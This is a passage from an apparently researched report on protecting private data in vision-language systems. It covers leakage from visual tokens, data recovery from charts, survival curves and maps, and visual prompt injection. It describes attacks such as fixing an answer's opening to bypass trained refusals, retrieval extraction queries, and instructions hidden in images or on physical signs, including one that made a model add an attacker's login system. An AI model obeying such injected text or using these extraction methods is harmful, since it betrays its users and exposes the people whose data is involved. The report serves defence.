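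The three apparent successes are also uncertain, because exact matching counts a misspelled name as hidden. If the model wrote "Ana Reyez", Ms Reyes's name would count as removed, though readers could still identify her. Longer items are more likely to contain a wrong character, and a date in a different format or an address with an extra line break would also fail to match. Young notes that all the leaked items appeared in their exact form, which supports the four failures but not the three successes.

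The paper also gives a figure of 88.6 per cent for a hybrid system that masks tokens and then filters the text. Young did not run that system. The figure assumes that the filter would catch 80 per cent of the four remaining types:

42.9% + 0.80 × 57.1% = 88.6%

Even if the assumption is right, 59 per cent of bills would still reveal at least one identifier. With four identifiers left on each bill and an independent 80 per cent chance of catching each, the filter would catch all four on only 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of bills.

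Token masking needs the same boxes as ordinary redaction. An operator who has those boxes can paint over the pixels inside them before the encoder receives the image, which prevents leakage between patches altogether. Young argues that masking reduces exposure while the model is running, but destroying the pixels reduces it more.

### Visual tokens as copies of the page

Visual tokens can also outlast the request that produced them. A service may store them to avoid processing the page again for a follow-up question, and developers may log them while debugging. Some systems compute the tokens on a phone and send them to a server for the remaining processing. Because the tokens are only lists of numbers, an operator might assume that nobody can read the page from them.

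*The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (Zhou, Wu and Jiang, June 2026) showed that this assumption can be wrong. The attacker in the paper has the visual tokens but not the image, the answer or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The attacker uses similar pages to train a decoder, a program that turns tokens back into a picture. A second program finds the part of the reconstructed picture that looks like text, and a third reads it.

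Each test page had other material and a five-character access code, which varied in position and size. Zhou and colleagues trained the attack on 96 pages and tested it on 24 pages with new codes, then repeated the experiment with 192 training pages and 48 test pages.

| Model | Separate vision encoder | Codes recovered, first test | Codes recovered, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | No | 21 of 24 | 42 of 48 |
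| Fuyu | No | 22 of 24 | 46 of 48 |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
| InternVL | Yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | – | 0 of 48 |

The attack nearly always found where the code was, even in the encoder-based models, but it couldn't read the characters in those models. In an encoder-free model, each token is close to a direct copy of the colours in one patch, so the decoder can rebuild the strokes of a letter. An encoder replaces much of that detail with information about what the patch means.

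Experiments on Gemma 4 show that the spacing of the tokens matters more than the amount of data in them. The model's tokens formed a grid of 12 rows and 22 columns, with 3,840 numbers in each token. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the grid down to 6 by 11, the attack recovered no codes. When they kept the full grid and reduced each token to 1,152 numbers, it recovered 16 of 24, although both reduced versions held a similar amount of data. Text runs horizontally, so losing columns harmed legibility more than losing the same share of rows.

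Some simple defences failed because they leave the grid intact. When Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the tokens, a retrained attack still recovered 18 of 24 codes. It recovered 19 when they heavily rounded the numbers instead.

The attack also worked on Gemma 4's key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that a language model uses to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. Edges in pictures rebuilt from the first layer's cache had a correlation of 0.42 with edges in the originals, compared with 0.0045 when the researchers shuffled the positions. The correlation fell to 0.15 by layer 12. These correlations measure the structure of the picture, so they don't show how often an attacker could read a code from the cache.

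Tokens from encoder-based models aren't safe to share, despite the zeros. Qwen3-VL can read a printed code when a user asks for it, so its tokens must contain the code in some form. The encoder blocks one kind of attack in the study, where the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. But anyone can download Qwen3-VL's weights, and an attacker who did could probably use the model's own language part to read the stolen tokens.

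An operator should therefore treat stored or transmitted visual tokens as copies of the page, with the same access rules, encryption and deletion dates. If the insurer deletes the invoice but keeps its tokens in a cache, it still has a copy of the invoice. The clinic also cannot anonymise a page by calculating the tokens itself and sending only those to a provider.

Zhou and colleagues recommend listing every cache, log, plugin and connection that can read the tokens and making the grid coarser before tokens leave a trusted system. A coarser grid would probably also stop the model from reading small print, so it might suit a program that sorts pages by type but not one that checks invoices.

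### Training a model to withhold

A developer can train a model not to repeat personal data. Unlike a text filter, a trained model can adjust what it discloses based on the image. But Cao, Zhang and colleagues found in *Beyond Output Suppression* (November 2026) that models trained this way still contained the information and could be made to reveal it.

Cao and colleagues made 5,000 images that combined a face with invented names, addresses, email addresses and other contact details. They then trained two open models with four existing methods that teach a model to give a safe answer. The leakage rate is the share of private items in the test images that the model writes out. They measured it once under normal conditions and once with the first few tokens of the answer fixed to the opening that the model would have written before this training.

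| Training method | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, normal | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, fixed opening | Qwen2.5-VL, normal | Qwen2.5-VL, fixed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 79.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 94.0% |
| MemFlex | 0.0% | 80.1% | 26.3% | 97.3% |
| DINM | 0.5% | 57.3% | 0.1% | 97.0% |
| Neural Gate | 0.0% | 72.9% | 0.0% | 53.8% |

Each token of an answer depends on the ones before it. Training makes a safe answer more likely than a revealing one, largely by changing how the answer starts. Once a revealing answer has started, the rest of it can be almost as likely as it was before training.

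Two further experiments support this account. Cao and colleagues compared the visual features (the vectors for the image inside the language model) before and after training, and found them nearly unchanged except in the last few layers. They then gave the model an image containing private text and, at a chosen layer, replaced its features with those of a copy with the text removed. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, which has 36 layers, the model still wrote out about 60 per cent of the private items after a swap at layer 30. It had already extracted that information before the layers that training changed most.

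An attacker can set the opening of an answer only with a copy of the trained model or through a service that lets users supply the opening. An attacker who also has the untrained model could use that instead. The finding therefore matters most to an operator who offers a trained model and lets users control how its answers begin.

Cao and colleagues propose a method called VIPE that changes the features as well as the answer. It compares the features of a private image, fₚ, with those of its masked copy, fₘ. The difference represents the private text, but removing all of it could damage the model's ability to read anything. VIPE therefore reduces only part of the difference:

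minimise ‖(I − P)(fₚ − fₘ)‖

Here P selects the directions that a harmless image uses, plus a few random ones that loosen the constraint. I − P selects everything else, which training shrinks.

With a fixed opening, VIPE reduced leakage to 0.04 per cent in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and to zero in Qwen2.5-VL. On a different set of private images, LLaVA still leaked 6.5 per cent of items, down from 67.3 per cent without training, and Qwen leaked 8.7 per cent, down from 81.7 per cent. On OCRBench v2, a test of reading text in images, LLaVA's score fell from 32.9 to 30.1 per cent and Qwen's rose from 32.8 to 32.9 per cent. Gradient ascent, an older method that trains a model away from private answers without teaching it a replacement, reduced those scores to 12.5 and 10.0 per cent respectively.

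Erasing features appears much stronger than teaching a model to refuse, but it's a poor fit for the insurer. The training applies to every request, so a model that can't read patients' names for an outsider can't read them for a claims handler either. The leakage rates also measure only what the model writes, not whether an attacker with a decoder like Zhou's could recover the text from the visual tokens.

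### Leaks from a collection of stored images

The private image can come from someone other than the person asking the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a database for material related to a request and gives it to the model along with the request. The insurer might store old invoices and photographs so that its model can compare a new claim with similar ones. The system could then retrieve Ms Reyes's handwritten note when a claimant asks about their own case.

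Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text*, attacked such systems using only queries. Each query combined random text, which made the search return varied images, with an instruction for the model to reproduce what it had received. They sent 500 queries to systems built on three collections: medical images, handwritten pages and captioned photographs.

The searches returned 101 different medical images. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which can produce images as well as text, generated close copies of 81 of them, or 46 by a stricter measure of similarity. If a scan has burned-in text, a close copy could reveal the patient's details as well as the condition.

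The handwritten pages leaked almost completely, even when the model answered only in text. Gemini reproduced more than 80 per cent of the words on each of the 75 pages that the searches returned. The searches also returned 105 photographs, and another model judged Gemini's descriptions of 73 of them to be accurate.

These queries reached only a small part of each collection. The 101 images from the medical database were about 0.13 per cent of its 79,789, and the random text kept retrieving the same ones. An attacker who knew what to look for could search more precisely. Newer models may refuse more often, but the study shows that a system's users can extract images they never uploaded.

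A text filter on the answer would miss the generated pictures and many of the descriptions. It is more reliable to have the search return only images that the person asking has permission to see. If the model needs old invoices only as examples of how to handle a claim, the insurer can also redact them before storing them.

### When an assistant reads the screen or the folder

In the examples so far, the clinic or the insurer has chosen what to send to the model. Assistants built into phones and computers can take in a private page without anyone uploading it. If Ms Reyes opened the clinic's invoice in a messaging app, an assistant that reads the screen could capture it.

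In November 2026, the encrypted messaging app Signal began blocking AI systems from capturing its screen where it could. *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) names Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini Intelligence as systems that can capture what is on the screen. Whittaker, Signal's president, argues that encryption can't protect a message once the operating system has copied it from the display. The copy may go to a database on the device or to a remote server, neither of which Signal controls.

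Robinson (2026) explains in *Signal turns on screenshot blocking to limit operating-system AI access* that the protection differs between devices. On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal blocks screenshots and screen recordings by default, but users can pause the block for ten minutes to take a screenshot. On Android, Signal waits to turn on its protection until it first detects an assistant trying to read the screen, because on many Android versions it can't reliably detect blocked screenshots and tell users why they failed.

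In 2025, Signal blocked screenshots on Windows 11 to keep its messages out of Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds. Signal can't offer the same protection on Macs, because Apple provides no clearly documented way to block screenshots. It advises users of macOS 27 to add Signal to the list of apps that Siri is not allowed to access.

Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. An assistant might still find the same content in the device's files, and users can turn the protection off, which also exposes the people they write to. Signal's message-deletion timer doesn't delete copies an assistant has already made. Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a documented way to exclude an app from all AI access.

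Blocking a screenshot, like destroying pixels, protects data before the model runs, but it hides the whole screen. To let an assistant read the invoice total but not the handwritten note, Ms Reyes would need a redacted copy.

Agents that work with files on a computer raise the same problem. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports a ruling of 2 December 2026 in *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, had let a project in OpenAI's Codex read a folder on his own drive that contained Airbnb's confidential documents. He told the company's lawyers that "Nothing has been uploaded," but acknowledged that the AI had examined an expert report.

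The case had a protective order, a court order limiting how the parties may use each other's confidential material. Its AI clause came from a template in the *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. The template requires anyone who submits such material to an AI tool to ensure that they can delete it afterwards, that no unauthorised person can access it, and that the tool runs in a secure environment. The parties had strengthened the clause to require each of them to certify these safeguards in writing before submitting any material.

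Magistrate Judge Jennifer B. Wieland ruled that giving the program access to the files counted as submitting them, even though they stayed on Tillman's drive. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move that material to where the tools couldn't access it. She awarded Airbnb the cost of briefing its sanctions motion, but refused to ban AI from the whole case. She was interpreting one order between two parties, so other courts may read other agreements differently.

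Robinson notes that Tillman also admitted he could not certify what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems. The clinic would face the same difficulty if it promised patients that it could delete everything an agent had read. It can avoid a promise it can't check by keeping original invoices outside any folder an agent can open.

### Matching the protection to the need

On current evidence, token masking isn't the best choice for any of these needs, because destroying the pixels uses the same boxes and removes more information. The other methods can be combined, for instance by redacting the handwritten note before upload and filtering the patient's name from the answer.

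| Need | Where to protect the data | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| An outside company must not receive an item | In the pixels, before upload | The detector and reviewers find every copy |
| The model must tell people apart without knowing who they are | In the pixels, with labels such as "[PATIENT]" in place of names | Each person has the same label throughout |
| The model needs a name to match a claim, but its summary must not repeat it | In the answer | The operator trusts whoever runs the model and restricts access to unfiltered logs |
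| An organisation's own model should never disclose a certain kind of data | In the pixels, with feature erasure as an extra layer | Tests on the organisation's own documents show how much still leaks |
| Visual tokens will leave the organisation or stay in storage | In the pixels, with strict access and deletion rules for the tokens | The operator knows every place that stores them |
| Several customers can query a collection of images | In the pixels, before storage, with a permission check on every search | The check runs before the model receives an image |
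| An assistant can read a screen or folder | Before capture, by blocking access to the app or keeping originals elsewhere | The assistant has no other route to the same files |

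## Publishing charts and maps without giving away the data behind them

The bar heights on Ms Reyes's invoice show how many physiotherapy sessions she had each month, even if the invoice has no name on it. The clinic has the same problem when it publishes charts of staff pay or patient numbers in its annual report. It can't stop readers from recovering some of the data from a chart, but it can decide how much detail to draw and check that no mark or combination of marks describes one identifiable person.

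### Reading values back from a chart

To read an unlabelled bar, a person or program finds two labelled marks on the axis, works out how many units each pixel represents, and measures the bar. If the labels v₀ and v₁ are at pixel positions p₀ and p₁, and the top of the bar is at p, then

value = v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) × (p − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose the pay chart in the clinic's report has an axis from 0 to 200,000 dollars that is 400 pixels tall. Each pixel represents 500 dollars, so a bar 137 pixels tall represents 68,500 dollars, with a rounding error of at most 250 dollars. If that bar shows the pay of the clinic's only pharmacist, anyone who knows her job can work out her salary to within about 0.4 per cent.

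Counts are even easier to recover because they are whole numbers. If ten sessions take up 200 pixels on Ms Reyes's chart, each session is 20 pixels tall, and a measurement off by several pixels still rounds to the right count.

Researchers have long extracted data from published charts with programs such as WebPlotDigitizer, in which the user marks the axes and clicks on each data point. This method is accurate but slow, which gave published charts some practical protection. A vision-language model (VLM) can produce a whole table from a chart in seconds.

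### How accurately vision models read charts

*Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that models extracting a table from a chart get the table's layout right far more often than its values. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the correct rows and columns for 194 of 200 charts. The researchers then drew 50 other charts with and without printed values and asked for complete tables. The average error was 1.3 per cent with the printed values and 7.2 per cent without them.

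Their main test used 3,600 charts without printed values. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the largest value in each chart:

| Model | All charts | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 5.94 | 3.83 | 5.56 | 4.79 | 9.24 | 13.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.72 | 3.78 | 4.35 | 2.63 | 11.58 | 28.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.49 | 10.53 | 6.43 | 5.77 | 4.59 | 8.83 |
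| He and colleagues' own small model | 4.87 | 5.66 | 7.93 | 0.85 | 5.73 | 3.21 |

On a pay chart whose tallest bar is $200,000, Gemini's average error for bar charts would be about $7,600, roughly 30 times the rounding error from counting pixels. Wrong values are also hard to notice in a tidy table. One practitioner interviewed by He and colleagues had often seen models repeat the same value in several consecutive cells.

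*Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (Berkane, Wang and Majumder, 2026) tested models on 1,000 more crowded charts made from World Bank data, again without printed values. Each extracted table was scored from 0 to 100, with no credit for values more than 10 per cent off. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.83, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.99 and GPT-5.1 scored 51.26. The main errors were misread values and missing points. Grouped bar charts were the easiest, with a score of 95.18 for Gemini, and area charts were the hardest, with 79.20.

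Someone who wants the data can get a more accurate table by asking the same model several times and taking the median for each cell. Berkane and colleagues did this with up to 20 attempts, which raised the score of one cheap model, Seed 1.6 Flash, from 35.08 to 43.17, at a total cost of less than 15 dollars for all 1,000 charts. Tables on which the attempts disagreed tended to be less accurate, so the user can also tell roughly which ones to distrust. Taking the median doesn't correct errors that the model makes every time.

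Newer models have replaced all of these and probably read charts better. The scores also measure only what a model writes after looking at the picture. An agent that can run code can count the pixels, as it can with the gap left by a redacted name. The clinic should therefore assume that a determined reader can recover any value to about the nearest pixel.

### Rebuilding patient data from survival curves

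Medical researchers have shown how much a precise reading of a chart can reveal. Reports of clinical trials often include a Kaplan–Meier curve, which shows the share of patients who have not yet had an event, such as death or the return of a disease. The curve starts at 100 per cent and drops at each event. A table below it usually lists the number at risk, meaning the patients who are still in the study and have not had the event. Statisticians call patients censored if they leave the study, or it ends, before they have an event. Censoring reduces the number at risk without lowering the curve.

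If *d* patients have an event while *n* are at risk, the curve falls from S₁ to S₂ = S₁ × (1 − d/n). Anyone who can read both heights can turn this around:

d = n × (1 − S₂/S₁)

Guyot, Ades and colleagues (2012), in *Enhanced secondary analysis of survival data*, built an algorithm on this relationship. Their example is a head and neck cancer trial in which 213 patients had radiotherapy alone. The curve first drops after 0.18 months, from 1 to 0.994. Multiplying 213 by the drop of 0.006 gives 1.3, so one patient had an event. At 0.91 months the curve falls from 0.989 to 0.979 with 211 patients at risk, so two more had events.

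The numbers at risk help estimate how many patients were censored. After ten months the curve is at 0.608. If nobody had left early, about 130 of the 213 patients would remain, but the table lists 122, so about eight were censored. The algorithm spreads these evenly over the ten months, calculates the events at each drop, and adjusts the number censored until the result matches the table. It then does the same for the next ten months. The output has one row per patient, giving a time and whether the patient had the event.

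To test the method, three people each read six pairs of published curves twice. When the numbers at risk and the total number of events were available, the rebuilt survival probabilities differed from the published ones by 0.27 percentage points on average, and the median times by about 1 per cent. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events happen in two groups, was typically within 2 per cent. Without either count, its typical error rose to about 20 per cent. Guyot and colleagues recommend that all trials publish both, because other researchers need them to combine results.

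These checks compare summary statistics, so they don't show that each row matches a real patient. Tai, Wang and Wells (2026), in *Pseudo-IPD Reconstruction from Published Kaplan-Meier Curves under Unidentified Within-Interval Censoring*, explain why it may not. The curve and the table do not reveal when patients were censored between two entries in the table. If *C* patients were censored in an interval with *J* drops, the number of ways to distribute them around the drops is

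(C + J)! / (C! × J!)

With eight censored patients and ten drops, there are 43,758 possibilities. The event times are much better determined, because each drop shows when an event happened.

Two teams have since used GPT-5 to automate most of the work. In *KM-GPT*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested their program on 540 plots of invented patient data, so they knew the right answers. It processed 538 of them, read every number-at-risk table correctly, and had a median error of half a percentage point in the survival probabilities. An older program, SurvdigitizeR, failed on 178 of the plots.

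*StochIKM* (Ke, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 108 patient groups from published cancer trials. GPT-5 could not separate four of the curves because pairs shared a colour and differed only in line style. The paper's main table covers 97 groups (its abstract mentions 79), and for all 97 the program reproduced the numbers at risk exactly and the median survival to within a month. But the program rejects any dataset that doesn't match the numbers at risk, so the exact match is not evidence that the dataset's rows are right.

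Many survival curves also have small ticks that mark when each patient was censored. Ke and colleagues found that current models can't read these ticks reliably, because authors draw them in different ways and neighbouring ticks merge. They calculate that reading the ticks and the curve perfectly would recover the original data, except for events that happened at the same time. A trial with few patients therefore has a good reason to leave the ticks out.

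A rebuilt row has no name and little personal information, so the risk from one curve in a large trial is low. The risk is higher in a small trial, where a neighbour who knows that somebody took part and roughly when they died could pick out their row. Separate curves for subgroups add to the risk. If the curves for women, people over 65 and carriers of a gene all drop at 4.37 months, one patient probably belongs to all three groups.

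### Turning dots on a map into addresses

A dot on a map can reveal more than a bar on a chart, because readers may be able to use its position to identify someone. *Ensuring Confidentiality of Geocoded Health Data* (2014) explains that once a reader has an address, directories and property records may show who lives there.

Brownstein, Cassa and colleagues (2006), in *An unsupervised classification method for inferring original case locations*, measured how precisely a reader could recover addresses. They had earlier found 19 articles in five major medical journals that plotted more than 19,000 patient addresses. To avoid exposing those patients again, they made a test map of Boston with 550 randomly chosen buildings as the homes of invented patients. They then recovered the addresses in five steps:

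1. Load the picture of the map into mapping software.
2. Match points on its outline to a map with known coordinates, so that every pixel corresponds to a place.
3. Sort the pixels by colour to find those that belong to patient dots.
4. Extract the dots as separate shapes.
5. Calculate the centre of each dot.

| | Low-resolution map | Journal-quality map |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 50 dots per inch | 266 dots per inch |
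| Ground covered by one pixel | About 51 metres | About 10 metres |
| Exact building found | 144 of 550 (26%) | 432 of 550 (79%) |
| Distance from the right building | 28.9 metres on average | 14 metres at most |

Lowering a map's resolution is therefore weak protection. On the low-resolution map, the right building was among the nearest five for about half of the patients. Fourteen-metre accuracy may not be enough to single out a flat in a tower block, but it can be enough to identify a family in a suburb. Brownstein and colleagues' success rates may be somewhat high because they placed each dot exactly at the centre of a building, and positions on real maps are often less accurate.

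In *Spatial confidentiality and GIS*, Curtis, Mills and Leitner (2006) took a newspaper map of Hurricane Katrina deaths and traced many of them to the actual address or one close by. Both studies used ordinary mapping software, so an agent that can run such software could probably repeat the steps with little help.

### Working out what a figure leaves out

A clinic might try to protect small groups by leaving them out of a chart. Suppose a stacked bar shows that it treated 47 people for four conditions in March, with three visible parts of 21, 14 and 9 and the fourth hidden. The visible parts add up to 44, so the reader knows that three people had the fourth condition. If the clinic leaves a blank space in the bar for the hidden part, the reader can also get the number from the height of the space.

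The clinic can solve this by also hiding the 9 and drawing the two parts as a single block, so the reader learns only that 12 people had one or the other of the conditions. This works only if the block has no line between its two parts and no other chart gives either number. If the report also has yearly totals for each condition, the reader can subtract the other months to find the hidden numbers, so the clinic has to hide a second month.

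Percentages can reveal counts too. A reader who sees that 6.4 per cent of the 47 patients had the fourth condition can work out that the count must be three. Empty categories can also reveal information about individuals. If a chart shows all six of the clinic's nurses in one pay band, it discloses the band of every nurse.

Two figures that are each safe to publish can reveal private information when compared. Slides from Safe Researcher Training (2025) show a table of people by age and social grade, and a second version that leaves out anyone with diabetes. In the higher social grades, the first table has 11 people aged 65 or over and the second has 10, so one person in that group has diabetes, although no number in either table looks small. The slides say there is "no theoretical solution" and suggest higher minimum counts, which make such small differences less likely.

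The same thing happens between editions. If the clinic updates its chart after a single new patient, anyone who kept the old version can see which part grew. Changing the categories is also risky. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) gives the example of a table with age bands 0–4 and 5–9 and another with 0–5 and 6–10. Subtracting the 0–4 count from the 0–5 count gives the number of five-year-olds.

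Some charts disclose individuals' data directly. In a scatter plot, each point usually represents one person. UK Data Service's *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* includes a scatter plot in which a reader can pick out somebody aged 35 who earns about £42,000. People whose points lie far from the rest are the easiest to recognise. The ends of a box plot of earnings may show exactly what the lowest and highest earners make. Some programs end a histogram's axis at the largest value in the data, which discloses that value even if its bar is too small to see.

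### Data stored behind the picture

A chart file can contain far more data than the chart displays. When someone copies a chart from Excel into PowerPoint, one paste option embeds the whole workbook in the slide, including sheets the chart doesn't use. A recipient can open the workbook by choosing to edit the chart's data. Even if the clinic's pay chart shows only averages for each job, the embedded workbook may list every employee. A chart that only links to a workbook usually still keeps a copy of the plotted values.

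Pivot tables, which summarise long lists in Excel, have a similar problem. Excel normally saves a copy of the source records, called the pivot cache, with the table so the user can rearrange the summary quickly. The cache stays in the file after someone deletes the sheet with the original list, and double-clicking a total can bring the individual records back. In 2012, Islington Council in London answered a request for information with spreadsheets whose pivot tables still held the personal details of more than 2,000 residents. The UK's data protection regulator later fined the council £70,000.

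In a PDF, a chart may consist of drawing commands instead of pixels. Each bar is a rectangle whose coordinates are often given to a hundredth of a point (a point is 1/72 of an inch). If the pay chart's axis is 300 points tall, a hundredth of a point represents about seven dollars, compared with 500 dollars per pixel in the image. The commands can also include separate entries for scatter points that overlap on the page, as well as points outside the visible area. ChartDetective, a tool that He and colleagues mention, extracts data from charts stored this way.

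As with metadata, none of this reaches a VLM that receives only an image of the page. But anyone with the file can recover it, and an agent that can open the file with other software may recover it too.

### Preparing a figure for publication

Statistical offices deal with these problems through statistical disclosure control, a set of methods for preventing published figures from revealing facts about individuals. UK Data Service advises checking the table behind a graph instead of the graph itself. The clinic would therefore write out the numbers and the count of people behind each mark, then compare them with the report's text, its other charts and earlier editions. If something is unsafe, it can choose from these methods, starting with wider categories:

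| Method | What it protects | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Combine categories or use wider bins until each has enough people | Small groups and extreme values | Differences within the combined groups |
| Hide a small value and at least one other in the same row and column | Values that a reader could find by subtraction | Some harmless values as well |
| Round every value to the same base | Exact counts and small differences between editions | Small but real changes, and totals that add up exactly |
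| Add jitter, which moves each point by a random amount | The exact values of individual points | Accuracy, and some weak patterns |
| Replace dots on a map with shaded areas | Addresses | Local clusters and patterns that cross boundaries |
| Remove the scales from the axes | The values behind a shape | The size of any difference |
| Export the finished chart as a flat image | Workbooks, caches and exact coordinates | Sharp enlargement, selectable text and easy reuse |

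The minimum count depends on the data. The Government Analysis Function treats counts of one and two as usually risky, while UK law requires at least five returns behind any business statistic. The UK Data Service uses ten as an example, but notes that offices often publish counts of two or three cancer cases for the whole UK because almost nobody could identify the patients. The same count for the clinic's town could identify a patient.

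Charts of money need another check, because one contributor can dominate a total. Suppose a bar shows that employers paid the clinic 105,000 dollars for staff treatment. The largest employer paid 90,000, the second largest 12,000, and several others 3,000 in total. The second employer can subtract its own payment from the total and estimate the largest payment at 93,000, only 3.3 per cent too high. A common rule requires the combined payments of all but the two largest contributors to be at least a set share of the largest payment, say 10 per cent. Here they are 3.3 per cent, so the clinic should combine the bar with another.

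After changing the numbers, the clinic has to redraw the chart. If it rounds the labels but leaves the bars at their original heights, a reader can measure the exact values. It should make the new chart in a new file that contains only the protected table, in case somebody shares the file instead of the image. Blind readers also need alternative text for a flat image, and the clinic should write that text from the protected table.

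Jitter gives less protection than it appears to. After a small shift, an unusually high earner is still far from everyone else, and a dot in the countryside may still be closest to the right house. Publishing the same data repeatedly weakens the protection further, because someone can average the copies. Cassa, Wieland and Mandl (2008) demonstrated this with blurred home addresses in *Re-identification of home addresses from spatial locations anonymized by Gaussian skew*. If each copy is shifted independently, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so averaging ten copies reduces a typical error of 100 metres to about 32. The clinic can avoid this by saving the shifts and reusing them in every edition.

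Removing the scales has a similar weakness. The UK Data Service suggests removing them for survival curves and for charts that need to show only a shape, but warns that readers can recover the scale from a couple of summary statistics published elsewhere. If the text gives the median and one quartile, and a reader can find both on the chart, those two points are enough for the calculation at the start of this section.

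### Why filters miss charts, and what can check them

A text filter can't find the pharmacist's salary because the chart shows it only as the height of a bar. A VLM that looks for identifiers printed as words will miss it too.

An operator could ask a VLM to turn the chart into a table and then check the table against the minimum count. This might catch obvious cases, but small counts would be unreliable. On a chart whose largest value is 47, an average error of 4 per cent is about two people, which is too much to tell a count of three from a count of five. The chart also may not show how many people each mark represents. A bar at 68,500 dollars looks the same whether it is the average for 200 nurses or the salary of one pharmacist.

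A reliable automatic check therefore needs the original data. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes ACRO, a free tool that checks tables, plots and statistical models as researchers produce them. It separates results that carry a substantial risk of disclosing private data from those that need a closer look, and researchers choose a remedy that a human checker then approves. The paper says earlier tools based on fixed rules can't deal with disclosure through subtracting one related output from another. No established equivalent appears to exist for a finished chart whose data the operator doesn't have, such as one in a PDF from another organisation. If the clinic can't get the underlying counts for such a chart, leaving it out is safer.

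## Recognising instructions hidden in images

Unlike the clinic, an insurer that receives the clinic's invoice has to worry that somebody may have written "approve this claim" across the photographed note before the file arrived. Comparing versions of the file doesn't expose this, so the insurer has to recognise the words as an instruction that its own employee never gave.

### Why a model may obey words in a picture

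Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, write the output *y* of a VLM as

y = D(T(p) ⊕ I(x))

T turns the typed prompt *p* into a list of vectors, I does the same for the image *x*, and ⊕ joins the two lists end to end. D, the language part of the model, writes the answer from the combined list. If the image contains a sentence the model can read, the meaning of that sentence is in the same list as the user's request. Nothing in the list reliably records who wrote the sentence, since the clinic, a forger and the insurer's own employee could all produce the same pixels.

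Developers train models to put the user's request ahead of text in files, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. Some tasks also require the model to follow written instructions, such as when a user photographs a form and asks for help filling it in as directed. Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, argues that models are useful because they follow instructions, and that teaching them to tell good instructions from bad ones was then an intractable problem.

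Written words could mislead vision models even before those models could follow instructions. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, classified the apple as an iPod. The word influenced the classification more than the fruit's appearance did.

By October 2023, GPT-4V could read a sentence in a picture and act on it. Willison describes an image by Riley Goodside that looked like a blank white square but contained instructions in off-white text. When Goodside asked what was written in the image, the model followed the instructions, replying that it didn't know and mentioning a sale at Sephora.

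The better a model reads text, the more vulnerable it is to faint writing hidden in an image. Zhang and colleagues tried faint writing on three older open models, and it had no effect because the models couldn't read black text on a white background.

### What can carry an instruction

| Carrier | What a person would notice | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain printed text | All of it, if anyone looks | A way to get the image to the model |
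| Small or low-contrast text | Little or nothing at normal size | The same, and usually some trials to find text that the model can still read |
| A sign or label in a photographed scene | An ordinary-looking sign | Access to the place, but not to the model |
| Optimised pixel changes | Slight noise, or nothing | The model's weights, or similar public models to practise on |

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, tested whether written instructions on everyday photographs could make GPT-4-turbo output a fixed phrase instead of describing the picture. In large, bright letters, 12 different wordings succeeded in 73 to 100 per cent of attempts. In letters coloured to blend into the background, the best version succeeded in 64 per cent. Smaller text was harder for people to notice, but below a certain size the model stopped responding to it.

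These rates are probably too high for the insurer's case, because Nagaraja and colleagues sent each picture without a user's question. The model had only the instruction in the image to follow.

An attacker can use a printed sign to give a vision model instructions without having access to the system. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed printed text on objects such as posters and paper bags, where a model's camera would see it. They chose the wording and position in advance, without querying the target system or knowing what its user would ask. Across ten models, the attack succeeded in 70 to 98 per cent of simulated cases. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, it succeeded in more than 80 per cent of cases, even when distance and lighting changed. An insurer could encounter the same kind of attack in a claimant's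 photograph of a damaged car with a notice in its window.

Some of the evidence on how more recent commercial models handle faint text comes from DeepKeep, which sells protection for AI systems. In July 2026 it announced a vulnerability it calls InkJect. Davison (2026) reports in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* that the attacker hides instructions in an image stored in a public code repository, which a model then reads as part of a programming task. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker full access to the website.

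DeepKeep names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable. Its announcement gives no success rates, and the company gains if customers fear the attack. The announcement is reasonable evidence that the attack can work on these models, but not that it often works.

### Typed and pictured text compared

*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), a study by researchers at Cisco, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts as typed text and as pictures of text. Every prompt asked for harmful help, and an attempt counted as a success if the model gave any. The results therefore measure whether a model can read a picture and whether it then refuses, not whether a stranger can override a user's wishes.

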